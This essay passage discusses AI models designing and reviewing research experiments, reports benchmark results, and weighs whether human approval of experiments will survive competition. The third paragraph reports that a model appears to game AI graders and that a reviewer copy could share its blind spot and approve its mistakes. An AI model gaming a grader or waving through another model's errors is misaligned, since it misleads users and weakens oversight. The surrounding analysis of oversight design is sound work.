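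The benchmark also measures agreement with opinions. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, and ideas that reviewers like can turn out badly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used experimental results instead. On eight problems in AI research, a model designed one experiment after another, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

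Both findings can be true, because choosing the next experiment with feedback is a different skill from predicting what colleagues will think of a plan. Together they suggest that a person who overrules a strong model on purely scientific grounds may sometimes make the research worse. That person's judgement is probably more useful for deciding whether the work should happen.

There is less evidence from biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers. The task is close to what a laboratory would want from an AI reviewer, but 21 results are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

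The proposing system could also exploit an AI reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If the reviewer is a copy of the proposing model, it might share the same blind spot and approve the proposer's mistakes. An AI reviewer is therefore easiest to justify as an additional check that can block an experiment or send it to a person, but cannot overrule that person's refusal.

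### Whether approval will last

Supporters of human approval as a safeguard can argue that a ranked list of experiments stops being advice if nobody can refuse it. King also notes that mistakes are more serious in a laboratory than in a chat, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

Others see approval as a bottleneck that competition will remove, as Gwern's argument about tools and agents implies. Some designers of self-driving laboratories already treat it as a bottleneck. Kristiadi and colleagues write that human inputs are "ideally minimal or at least non-blocking", and that making the search wait for an expert is incompatible with the spirit of such laboratories.

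This pressure should depend mostly on how long the experiments take. With four-hour rounds and 12-hour waits, a laboratory that drops approval gets its answer in a quarter of the time. With 60-day rounds, it saves less than 1 percent of the time, which hardly justifies the risk of an accident. Competing laboratories are therefore likely to drop approval of individual experiments first in fast chemistry, materials science and computer-based research, unless a law or a funder imposes the same requirement on everyone. Short experiments are not necessarily safer, though, since two chemicals can react violently in a second.

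Approving a range of experiments in advance should survive competition better, because it requires only one wait. Labs would then be under pressure to seek approval for larger ranges. Five ingredients at ten concentrations each allow 100,000 mixtures, which would take one person about eight years to review at ten minutes each. The approver therefore has to rely on a general reason why every mixture is safe, such as the use of tiny quantities in a sealed chamber.
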